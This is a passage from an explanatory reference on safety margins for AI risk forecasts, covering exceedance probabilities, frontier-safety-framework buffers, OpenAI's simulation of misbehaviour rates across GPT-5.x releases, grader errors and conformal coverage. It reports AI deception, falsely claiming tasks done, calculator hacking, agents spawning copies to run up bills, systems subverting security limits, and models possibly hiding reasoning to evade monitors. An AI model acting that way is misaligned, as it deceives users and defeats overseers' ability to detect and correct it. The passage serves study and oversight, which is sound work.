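Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

For the operator, A means that the log still applies to the next job. Suppose the log gives an exceedance probability of 0.1%. The operator thinks there is a 1% chance that the log no longer applies, for example because the provider has replaced the model, and a 20% chance of an exceedance if so. The total is

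0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.299%,

or about three times the logged figure. With the same two guesses, the effect on other logged figures is:

| Exceedance probability from the log | Total | Total ÷ logged figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 1.01 |
| 1% | 1.19% | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.30% | 3 |
| 0.01% | 0.21% | 21 |

Doubt about the log matters little for a 90% margin but a great deal for a 99.9% margin. In the third row, two thirds of the total comes from the 1% chance that the log no longer applies. In the last row, reducing the logged figure tenfold lowers the total by only 30%. An operator who needs a total of 0.1% has to reduce the 1%, by checking more often for changes, or the 20%, by choosing a margin that would also hold in unfamiliar conditions. A safety factor is an attempt to set such a margin, but the operator can't work out from the log how large the factor has to be.

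Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw by asking separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model derived from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For a log, the theory might be exchangeability, the model might be the choice to measure errors as ratios and pool repairs with conversions, and the calculation is the ranking of the errors. If the operator is 99% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the model given the theory, and 99.9% sure of the calculation, the chance that at least one is wrong is 2.1%. That raises the total in the example to about 0.5%.

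The calculation itself could also be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of working spreadsheets, and hospital studies that suggest 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve the wrong dose. They also cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. These figures come from other fields and don't measure how often a log of AI errors is misleading, but they make it hard to defend putting the chance of a mistake at only one in a million.

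A log can be too pessimistic, as it was in Besanson's replayed chats, and Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an ordinary probability could move it either way. When the estimate is close to zero, however, almost any other value is higher, so doubt raises the total probability. Their answer to the worry that some doubt always remains is that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that every argument is flawed, and the remaining risk may be small enough to accept.

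The 1% and the 20% are harder to defend because they are guesses. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises a similar move in debates about existential risk, where people assign a non-trivial probability to an implausible claim without much new evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the Challenger shuttle disaster, answers a related objection by arguing that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is itself an option. This reply works well for an operator. Providers often replace models, so it is not implausible that the log is out of date, and using the logged 0.1% unchanged assumes there is no chance of this. But the total depends heavily on the guesses. It would be 0.12% if the 20% were 2%, and 1.1% if it were 100%. The formula is therefore a poor way to calculate an exact margin, though it does give good reason to distrust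 a very small logged figure.

### Buffers in frontier safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable AI models want to act before the first catastrophe, so they can't wait for one to appear in a log. Several have published frameworks that define dangerous levels of capability and the protections each level requires. To act in time, a developer needs to respond while a model is still some distance below the dangerous level.

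Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes such a distance. Its "critical capability levels" are levels at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by helping with a cyberattack. Google tests its models for early signs of these levels and sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to show when a model may reach one before the next full assessment. Google calls the room this leaves a "safety buffer".

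The buffer works like a margin on a forecast. On a hypothetical test with a critical level of 60 points and an alert threshold of 45, the buffer is 15 points. That looks large enough if models have never gained more than 12 points between assessments, but it is too small if one has gained 20. Google's account of its risk assessment includes no such calculation, gives no size for the buffer and cites no past forecast error to support one. Google says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress is too fast for the buffer. It may also update a threshold after a model has reached it, if the model is still far from the critical level. This resembles correcting a margin after each outcome, but without a rule for how far to move it.

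Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists capability thresholds but doesn't state the size of any buffer below them. The numbers it contains define a threshold. For example, Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of 5). The policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. It also says Anthropic can't yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Without an agreed test, nobody can measure how far below the threshold a model is.

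*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It argues that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A developer that has not chosen a tolerated risk has no α, so it cannot calculate how large its margin should be. These scores predate the current versions of Google's and Anthropic's frameworks.

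The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with part of the AI Act. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers who follow it are asked to quantify the safety margin, taking into account past gaps or limitations in their model evaluations and the risk that someone could get around the protections. This would connect the margin to a record of past errors.

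Such errors can be very large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common class of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A 15-point buffer above the first result would have been far too small. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show the least a model can do, but not the most.

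They also describe several ways a buffer can fail. The gap between the warning sign and the dangerous capability may be smaller than expected, both may appear at the same time, or a breakthrough may cause a sudden jump. A larger buffer or more frequent testing helps with a small gap, but not if the dangerous capability arrives without any warning sign. A buffer of any size is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a sea wall built for a known worst case.

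### Arbitrary factors and unbounded worst cases

A stipulated factor can be arbitrary. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) notes that it is odd to calculate stresses to within 0.01% and then add a safety margin of 50% to 100%. Elishakoff (2004), in *Safety Factors and Reliability*, acknowledges that engineers often assign factors arbitrarily, but argues that the factors make much more sense in terms of probability. *Safety standards of flood defenses* likewise defends factors derived from an overall analysis of flood risk as "far from arbitrary". But such an analysis needs data on how loads and materials vary, so a better-justified factor tends to depend more on past data and therefore gives less protection against errors in those data.

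An operator who borrows a factor of 2 from bridge-building does not have the bridge engineer's justification for it. In the AgentTime runs, the typical forecast was off by more than a factor of 2 for all three agents, although most of the errors were overestimates.

Large factors also reduce how many jobs a machine can be scheduled to run. In an eight-hour night, it has room for eight jobs forecast to take 40 minutes each if the operator reserves 1.5 times the forecast, but only four if the operator reserves 3 times. Hansson makes the same point with trees. Thick trunks survive storms, but trees that put less material into strength may grow taller and take the light. People can also cancel some of the added safety by taking more risks. Hansson cites drivers who drove faster or braked later in cars with better brakes.

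A margin based on the worst case avoids an arbitrary factor only if somebody can identify the worst case. The Delta Commission could list the factors that raise the sea and estimate a maximum for each. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose AI system, and a stress test covers only the conditions its designers thought of. The quantity may also have no maximum, such as the bill run up by an agent that can rent servers and start more copies of itself.

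### Hard limits

The operator can often impose a maximum where none exists. The rule that stops every overnight job an hour after its forecast finish already limits overruns. A prepaid balance of $200 limits the night's bill to that amount, and an agent without permission to delete records can't delete them through its own account.

Such limits protect the operator even when every forecast is wrong. Suppose a runaway job could cost $50,000. At the logged probability of 0.1%, the expected loss is $50 per job, and at the corrected 0.3% it is about $150. With a $200 cap, the loss can't exceed $200 even if the job is certain to run away, so the operator doesn't need to know which probability is right.

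Engineers have long used similar limits. Hansson recommends removing a hazard where possible instead of containing it, which for an agent means withholding permissions it doesn't need. He also describes devices that shut a system down when control is lost, such as the dead man's handle that stops a train if the driver falls asleep. A time limit on a job serves much the same purpose.

A hard limit has drawbacks. It leaves a job unfinished if the job overruns, and a database conversion that stops halfway may be worse than one that finishes late, so the operator also needs a way to restore the old database. A limit also bounds only the quantity it applies to. A spending cap, for example, won't stop an agent from sending confidential files to the wrong address, which can cost less than a cent. And if an agent needs broad permissions to be useful, the operator can't remove the hazard without losing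 much of the benefit.

The limit can fail too. Barnett and Thiergart warn that future systems may become capable of subverting security measures, so something outside the agent's control has to enforce the limit. Engineers add independent barriers because any one of them can fail. Hansson imagines a ship so safe that, by a risk analyst's calculation, lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. He would still keep the lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong. An operator could similarly add a second spending limit at the bank. If each limit has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01%, but it could be close to 1% if the agent can change both limits with the same password.

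## Do errors logged on one model carry over to the next?

When a provider replaces a model, the operator has a log of errors on the old model and none on the new one. How useful the old errors are depends on what caused them. If forecasts were too low because the test environment was unrealistic, forecasts for the next model will probably be too low as well. If they were too low because of something peculiar to the old model, the log may be worthless.

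OpenAI's deployment simulation provides the fullest public evidence because Williams and colleagues published predicted and actual misbehaviour rates for three successive models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4).

### How the study worked

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample did not include business customers, coding agents or conversations with attached files, so the results provide little evidence about those uses.

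To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, the team replayed a random sample of GPT-5.2 conversations, and GPT-5 graded the new replies in 20 categories. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment or extremism, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The realised rates came from a two-week window that began a week after launch. The team forecast GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in the same way, but only after their realised rates were available.

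Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first kept each rate the same as under the previous model. The second was based on scores from OpenAI's standard tests, called Challenging Prompts, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The team converted these scores into rates by fitting past scores to past realised rates, which was possible for nine of the disallowed-content categories.

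For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before release. It predicted that the simulation would beat both simpler forecasts, and that no new type of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 responses. After release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any member looked at the outcomes. These forecasts came too late to inform the release.

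Once they had seen the outcomes, they found two mistakes. A programming error had weakened the Challenging Prompts forecasts. Someone had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate forecast look worse than it was. The p-values below give the probability of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if neither method were better:

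| Stage | Simulation against previous rate | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues warn against treating the last figure as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published at release, implied about 46.6 harassment violations per 100,000 responses. The revised April forecast used a more realistic simulation but was less accurate, at 36.5 against a realised rate of 63.4. An operator in the same position should log the 46.6, since that was the forecast available when OpenAI decided to release the model.

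### How accurate the forecasts were

Across the 60 pairs of forecast and realised rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because some categories are always a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets the order roughly right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

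The simulation usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. In the categories it shared with Challenging Prompts, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right for 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the six Challenging Prompts misses were on extremism, where the tests found no violations for either model and so predicted no change. Across all 20 categories, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of large changes.

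It did not beat the previous model's rate overall. For this comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. With a forecast rate p and an observed rate q, the score per response is

−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)],

and lower is better. Frequent behaviours dominate this score. The simulation forecast 127 fabricated facts per 100,000, GPT-5.2's rate had been 268, and the realised rate was 322. The simulation lost more on that category than its entire deficit over all 20. Its biggest gain was on lying about tools, where it forecast 198 and the realised rate was 207, up from 65 under GPT-5.2.

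The simulation predicted the outcome more accurately than the previous rate did in 11 of the 20 categories, measured by the ratio between forecast and outcome. These included 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The simulation is therefore most useful where a new model behaves very differently from the old one, but an operator can't know beforehand which categories those will be.

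OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the median error is a factor of 1.5 and that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The worst for GPT-5.4 was the 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking. The study's automated audit would have caught this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. Knowing that the behaviour existed was evidently not enough to forecast its rate two models later.

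### Unrealistic simulation and changed traffic

A forecast can miss because the simulation differs from real use, for example in how the browser tool responds, or because users of the new model send different messages. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also running GPT-5.4 on its own traffic after release. The gap between that run and the realised rate measures the simulation's lack of realism. The gap between that run and the original forecast measures the effect of changed traffic. The two multiply:

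realised ÷ forecast = (realised ÷ simulated on new traffic) × (simulated on new traffic ÷ simulated on old traffic).

If one factor is above 1 and the other below, they partly cancel. For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The prediction for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so lack of realism must account for a factor of at least 8. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves real users, which they have since fixed.

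The published rates for GPT-5.2 suggest that its large errors came from changed traffic rather than faults in the simulation. On GPT-5.1's traffic, the simulation forecast 6.2 cases of help with violent wrongdoing per 100,000. On what appears to be GPT-5.2's own traffic, it gave 26.2, close to the realised 24.9. Self-harm and sexual content followed the same pattern. A change to the simulation between those runs could also explain the difference. The cause matters to an operator because faults in a simulation are easier to fix than changes in what users want.

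Traffic also changes while a model stays in service. The median category varied more within deployments than between them, but the categories that varied most, from about the 75th percentile up, differed more between models. So for a typical category, the age of a logged error may matter as much as which model produced it, while the most volatile categories can jump when the model changes. Williams and colleagues originally used a long period of past traffic and now think the most recent weeks might have worked better.

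Even very old traffic has some value for forecasting. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Forecasts made from 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent traffic.

### A margin worked across three releases

Williams and colleagues do not calculate a margin. The figures in this part are this reference's own calculation from their rounded tables. The error is the realised rate divided by the forecast. For the nine categories of disallowed content with published figures for all three models, the ratios are:

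| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 1.54 | 0.62 | 3.54 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.04 | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Hate | 1.88 | 0.64 | 1.55 |
| Harassment | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.38 | 4.02 | 1.00 |
| Violence | 1.08 | 2.04 | 1.19 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 1.11 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Sexual content | 0.82 | 2.35 | 1.20 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 3.85 | 0.67 |

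The split conformal rank rule sets a 90% margin from nine errors equal to the largest of them. For GPT-5.1 the largest is 2.04, so the operator would multiply each GPT-5.2 forecast by 2.04. Three of the nine GPT-5.2 categories exceed this factor: violent wrongdoing, self-harm and sexual content. The ratio for violence is 2.036, just under the unrounded margin of 2.043, but the published rates are rounded too coarsely to settle which is larger.

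Three exceedances in nine is far above the 10% target, but it is weak evidence that the errors changed. If all 18 errors were exchangeable, the chance that the three largest would all belong to GPT-5.2 is

(9 × 8 × 7) ÷ (18 × 17 × 16) = 10.3%.

If violence counts as a fourth exceedance, the chance falls to 4.1%, so whether the result would pass a conventional 5% test depends on how a single ratio is rounded.

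Pooling the two models gives 18 errors. The 80% margin is the 16th smallest error, 2.35, and the 90% margin is the largest, 4.02. Across all 20 categories of GPT-5.4, four errors exceed the 80% margin (calculator hacking, extremism, emotional reliance and fabricated facts) and one exceeds the 90% margin. These counts are close to the 3.2 and 1.1 expected if the errors are exchangeable.

The exceedance counts are good, but the margin failed very badly for calculator hacking. The 90% margin raised a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 to a limit of 6.8, and the realised rate was 35.2. The errors used to set the margin include none from 11 of the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, including calculator hacking. Those 11 account for three of the four exceedances at 80% and the only one at 90%. Nothing in the log justifies treating deception as another type of disallowed content, and an operator who did so got about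 the right number of exceedances by chance.

The log also provides less evidence than its 18 entries suggest, because all nine ratios for a release come from the same simulation, period and system prompt, so one fault can shift many of them together. For GPT-5.1, seven of the nine forecasts were too low. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were also retrospective, and a team that already has access to the answers may, even unintentionally, choose a method that fits them, so errors on forecasts made in advance could be larger.

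A cautious operator could treat each release as a single entry and log only its worst ratio. For the nine shared categories, the entries are 2.04, 4.02 and 3.54. The larger of the first two, 4.02, covered GPT-5.4's 3.54, but the larger of two past entries has only a two in three chance of covering the next. A margin with a 90% chance of covering the next release's worst category needs nine past releases. OpenAI released five successors to GPT-5 in the eleven months to July 2026, and at that pace collecting nine would take about 20 months.

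The harassment forecasts are the best evidence that errors can carry over. They were too low by nearly the same factor each time (1.82, 1.92 and 1.74). Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by 1.87, the geometric average of the first two factors, gives 68, close to the realised 63.4. When an error is this stable, it is better to correct the forecast first and then add a much smaller margin. But harassment is only one of nine categories and was picked after the results were known, and the errors for extremism and self-harm were not similarly stable.

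### Keeping, discounting or restarting the log

After GPT-5.2, an operator setting margins for GPT-5.4 could have kept the errors from GPT-5.1, given them less weight or dropped them:

| GPT-5.1 errors | 80% margin | 90% margin | GPT-5.4 exceedances at 80% | GPT-5.4 exceedances at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 2.35 | 4.02 | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Half weight | 3.85 | 4.02 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
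| Dropped | 3.85 | 4.02 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The choice makes no difference at 90%, because the largest error was logged on GPT-5.2 and stays in the log either way. At 80%, halving the weight of the GPT-5.1 errors raises the margin by almost two thirds. With so few errors, the margin jumps from one logged value to the next, and a small shift in the weights can change which value applies.

The first realised rates for GPT-5.4 covered a window that closed three weeks after release. An operator who restarted the log at launch would have needed a temporary margin until then, based on the old log or a stipulated factor. Restarting is easier for a log of overnight jobs, where nine new outcomes can arrive within two weeks.

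Whether to restart the error log for a new model depends more on the forecasting method than on the model's name. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) tested a method that predicts a model's benchmark scores from a few of its known scores and the records of other models. For 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release plus five of the new model's scores, the method had a median error of 4.83 points. This was about the same as the 4.6 points for scores hidden from the existing records, though the two tests differed somewhat. The result suggests that a forecasting method can carry over to new models if the operator adds a few fresh measurements. However, benchmark scores measure ability, and rates of misbehaviour may be harder to predict.

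Changing the forecaster can change the errors greatly. In *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to predict how long other models would take to generate text. On the same 16 test cases, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were 99% too low on average and GPT-OSS-120B's were 90% too low. Claude Opus 5.5 was far more accurate, but its average error was still 4.5 times that of a simple statistical model fitted to 32 earlier cases. An operator who switched between these forecasters would have to start a new log, even if the workload stayed the same. So would an operator who replaced an overnight agent that forecasts its own running time.

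Changing a forecaster's prompt can invalidate the log even if the forecaster stays the same. When Molakalapalli and colleagues gave Claude five examples of measured times, its average error fell by 65% for one way of timing training runs and rose for another, so a single correction to the old log would not have covered both.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 responses. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said that the simulation had changed too much for a fair comparison between the GPT-5.5 forecasts and what had happened. It forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, but found no significant difference in harassment between simulations of Sol and GPT-5.5. Most of the drop therefore probably came from changes in the measurement or the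 traffic. A margin based on earlier ratios has no clear meaning for the new forecasts, whichever model they concern.

The operator can measure part of the new error before release by simulating the outgoing model on its own traffic, where the true rates are known. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5 and found a median error of a factor of 1.2. Most of the larger errors were in rare categories and were consistent with chance. This check can show whether the simulation has become more realistic, but not how traffic will change after the new model is released.

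The operator can also use the same run to correct the forecast, by multiplying the old model's realised rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's simulated rate. Any fault that affects both simulations equally cancels out. Across the nine shared categories, counting overestimates and underestimates alike, the correction raises the median error from 1.38 to 1.46 for GPT-5.1, but lowers it from 1.92 to 1.71 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.49 to 1.25 for GPT-5.4. The largest error grows from 2.0 to about 10 for GPT-5.1 and from 4.0 to 5.1 for GPT-5.2, and stays at 3.5 for GPT-5.4. The errors of about 10 and 5.1 are for extremism and self-harm, where some rates were around 1 per 100,000 or lower, so a handful of cases determined the result. This makes the correction risky for rare behaviours, though it is worth trying for common ones.

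On this evidence, an operator has good reason to keep the log after a model update if the forecasting method, the grader and the kind of use are unchanged. The operator can then use the new model's first outcomes to check whether the old errors still apply. If the use has changed gradually, giving older entries less weight is a reasonable compromise. If the forecasting method or the grader has changed, the old ratios measure something else, and the operator should restart the log or recalculate its entries.

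### When the grader is wrong

All the realised rates in the study are rates of what a grader flagged. Suppose the true rate of a behaviour is r, the grader catches a share s of real cases, and it wrongly flags a share f of innocent replies. The flagged rate is then

s × r + f × (1 − r).

If f is zero and s is the same before and after release, the grader's mistakes cancel out in the ratio of the realised rate to the forecast rate. With s at 50%, a true forecast rate of 10 per 100,000 and a true realised rate of 40 are recorded as 5 and 20, so the ratio is still 4. The margin is valid for the flagged rate, but the true rate is twice the flagged rate. An operator who promises customers fewer than 20 real incidents per 100,000 would have to keep the flagged rate below 10.

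False alarms distort the error ratio. Suppose the grader catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 20 in every 100,000 innocent replies. It would then record true rates of 10 and 40 per 100,000 as about 29 and 56, so a fourfold error would appear in the log as a factor of about 1.9. Because innocent replies vastly outnumber real incidents, even a tiny false-alarm rate can make forecasts look much more accurate than they are, which makes the safety margin too small.

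The grader may also make different mistakes on different models. The simulation for GPT-5.5 suggested an increase in fabricated facts. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms in this category, perhaps more for one model than the other. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 scored worse on hate speech because the grader penalised it for translating offensive text on request, which OpenAI's policy allows.

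Missed cases are harder to find than false alarms. OpenAI tested the monitor for its internal coding agents on transcripts that people had labelled. The monitor caught 97.6% of clearly serious cases and 69% of borderline ones. The team then removed the description of each type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a type that nobody had anticipated. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases as at least moderately severe, but it rated fewer than half of them high enough for the usual human review. If a new model misbehaves in a new way, the log could therefore show fewer problems even though the model is no better.

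In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, raises the more worrying possibility that later models showing far less misbehaviour have learned to avoid detection. The forecast and the realised rate would then fall together, and their ratio would stay near 1. This could affect several of the study's categories, because the grader judges deception partly from the model's written reasoning, which a future model might leave out or disguise.

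An operator who improves the grader can update the old entries if they have stored the simulated and real replies. The new grader can score both again to produce new ratios for past releases. Williams and colleagues similarly recalculated GPT-5's scores on Challenging Prompts after the graders had changed. A change in the simulation is harder to account for, because the operator has to run the old model again, and the provider may have withdrawn it.

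To estimate how much the grader misses, someone has to read replies it did not flag, which takes a lot of work when the behaviour is rare. If the true rate is 40 per 100,000 and the grader misses half, a reader would have to check about 5,000 unflagged replies, on average, to find one missed case. The operator can reduce the work by reading replies that scored just below the grader's threshold, but this sample will not include misbehaviour that the grader fails to recognise at all.

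## Is correct coverage on average enough?

Even if a log is accurate and still applies to the current model, a margin can meet its coverage target on average but give little protection when the operator needs it. This matters most for adaptive margins, because their guarantee under arbitrary drift applies only to average coverage.

### Correct coverage without protection

An operator who reserves unlimited time for nine jobs and none for the tenth gets exactly 90% coverage whatever the agent does. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues call this "cheating" in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) and note that a guarantee on average coverage alone does not rule it out.

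Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, distinguish the gap between average coverage and the target from the average size of the individual gaps. In the example, average coverage equals the 90% target, so the first gap is zero. But coverage is 10 points too high for nine jobs and 90 points too low for the tenth, so the individual gaps average 18 points.

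Bastani and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which coverage must be correct for each size of margin. An operator can check this by grouping past jobs by the margin they received and measuring coverage in each group. The cheating rule fails this check because its coverage is 100% for the unlimited margins and 0% for the others. Each group needs a fair number of jobs, since with 25 jobs and a true coverage of 90%, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points.

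A prediction can even have the right coverage for every job and still be useless. In an example adapted from Liang and colleagues, an operator predicts that each job will finish during the first 54 seconds of some minute, without specifying which minute. That would be true of about 90% of jobs for almost any agent. A margin with a single upper limit can't fail this way, but the example shows why an operator has to judge a margin's size as well as its coverage, as *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) also recommends.

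### A hundred exceedances in one week

Suppose an operator runs 100 jobs a week for ten weeks with a target overrun rate of 10%, and 100 of the 1,000 jobs overrun their reservations by 30 minutes each. The operator rents ten hours of spare machine time a week for overruns, and unused hours expire each Sunday.

| Exceedances | Overrun in the worst week | Spare time | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in every week | 5 hours | 10 hours | None |
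| 100 in week 6, none in other weeks | 50 hours | 10 hours | 40 hours |

Both cases meet the target exactly. If unused hours carried over, the operator would have 60 hours by week 6, and the cluster would do no harm. Average coverage is therefore a reasonable standard for something like an annual budget, where the surplus from quiet weeks can cover bad ones, but a poor one when each week's reserve can be used only in that week.

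If each job had an independent 10% chance of an exceedance, the chance of more than 20 exceedances in a week would be about 0.08%, and ten spare hours would look ample. But *conformalForecast* (2026) points out that neither marginal coverage nor a correct long-run rate implies correct coverage in every stretch of time. Zhai and colleagues add that when errors are very persistent, observed coverage may not follow a bell curve, so the usual error bars can mislead. Christoffersen's test can reveal a cluster of exceedances afterwards but doesn't limit it.

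An adaptive margin does limit clusters somewhat. The bound on its surplus of exceedances applies to any stretch of jobs, not just to the whole run. With a step of 2 minutes and errors of at most 60 minutes, the surplus over any stretch is at most 31, so a week of 100 jobs can have at most 41 exceedances. That is much better than 100, but at 30 minutes each, 41 exceedances would still need twice the weekly reserve.

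### The cost of holding the average too tightly

Bigger steps would hold the exceedance rate closer to its target. But Gui and colleagues show that if the errors are stable, increasing the step size past a certain point worsens coverage at each moment.

They track the surplus, which is the number of exceedances in the first T jobs minus αT, and require that after any number of jobs

|surplus| ≤ κ × T^(1−β).

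Here κ is a constant and β, between 0 and 1, sets how strict the requirement is. Dividing by T shows that the exceedance rate must be within κ/T^β of α. At β = 0 the requirement imposes little or no constraint. At β = 1 the surplus must stay below a fixed number forever, and ACI with a constant step achieves this.

To measure the cost, they imagine an ideal margin that has exactly 1 − α coverage on every job, given everything that happened before. They then count the jobs where one margin has an exceedance and the other does not. For the margins discussed here, the expected count equals the sum of the gaps between actual coverage and the target, job by job. For independent errors from one unchanging distribution, the lowest count that any rule can guarantee grows in proportion to

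T^max(1/2, β).

Part of this loss comes from having to learn the margin from past errors. With t past errors, the margin's coverage is off by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, and over T jobs these gaps add up to a total proportional to √T. No rule can avoid this, with or without a constraint.

The rest comes from the constraint. Even the ideal margin has exceedances at random, so its surplus wanders, with a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)T). With α at 10%, that is 150 after 250,000 jobs. The surplus that the constraint permits, with κ = 0.5, is very different for different values of β:

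| β | Permitted surplus after 250,000 jobs | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3,000 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 0.14 |

The random surplus grows like T^(1/2) and the limit like T^(1−β), so the limit grows more slowly than the surplus when β is above one half. At β = 0.3, chance alone will almost never bring the surplus near the limit. At β = 0.7, the limit is far smaller than ordinary chance variation, so the rule has to keep replacing good margins with bad ones just to correct the count.

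The growth rate of T^β follows from dividing the run into blocks of about T^(2−2β) jobs. Within a block, the ideal margin's surplus typically moves by about T^(1−β), the square root of the block's length. The blocks can be made just long enough that this movement exceeds what the constraint allows, so the rule must disagree with the ideal margin about T^(1−β) times per block. There are about T^(2β−1) blocks, so the total number of disagreements is about T^β.

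A simple rule achieves the best possible growth rate. It uses the ordinary split conformal margin, with two exceptions. If one more exceedance would take the surplus above its upper limit, the rule reserves unlimited time. If a job without an exceedance would take the surplus below its lower limit, the rule reserves nothing, which forces an exceedance. The cheating example relies on the same two moves, but this rule rarely uses them when the limit is loose.

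Gui and colleagues simulated 500 runs of 250,000 stable errors with a 90% coverage target. At β = 0.3 the limits added almost no disagreement, while at 0.5 and 0.7 the disagreement grew roughly as predicted. They also compared the simple rule with ACI using shrinking steps, holding both to the same long-run guarantee. ACI built up disagreement faster at all three values of β, even though it started from the correct margin. In theory, making a run 100 times longer multiplies the total disagreement at β = 0.3 by 10 for the simple rule and by 20 for ACI, and at β = 0.7 by 25 and 50. These simulations contain no drift, so they measure how much disagreement the limits add when errors are stable, but not how well the limits protect against drift.

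Most operators have no reason to force an exceedance. The paper's appendix allows separate upper and lower limits, and the looser limit determines how fast the total cost grows. An operator who drops the lower limit can still keep surplus exceedances below a fixed number, with the total cost growing only like √T. The drawback is that a period with few exceedances allows a later period with many. If only 2.5% of the first 1,000 jobs were exceedances, the surplus would be −75, and more than 80 exceedances in a row could follow before the upper limit took effect.

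### Assuming more about the drift

Liang and colleagues aim directly for correct coverage at each moment. They assume that outcomes are independent but let the distribution of errors change in unknown ways, suddenly or gradually. Their measure, *training-conditional regret*, adds up the expected gap between the target and each job's coverage given all earlier data. The cheating rule does very badly on this measure, adding 18 points per job.

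The simpler version of the method, DriftOCP, uses a predictor that comes from separate data. It works in rounds of 3, 9, 27 and so on jobs, and sets each round's margin from the errors of the round before. After every job, it looks back over stretches of every length within the round. For each stretch, it divides the difference between the actual and expected number of exceedances by the square root of the number of jobs in the stretch. If any result passes a threshold, the method starts again with a round of three jobs. It checks every stretch because too many exceedances in one month can cancel out too few in another.

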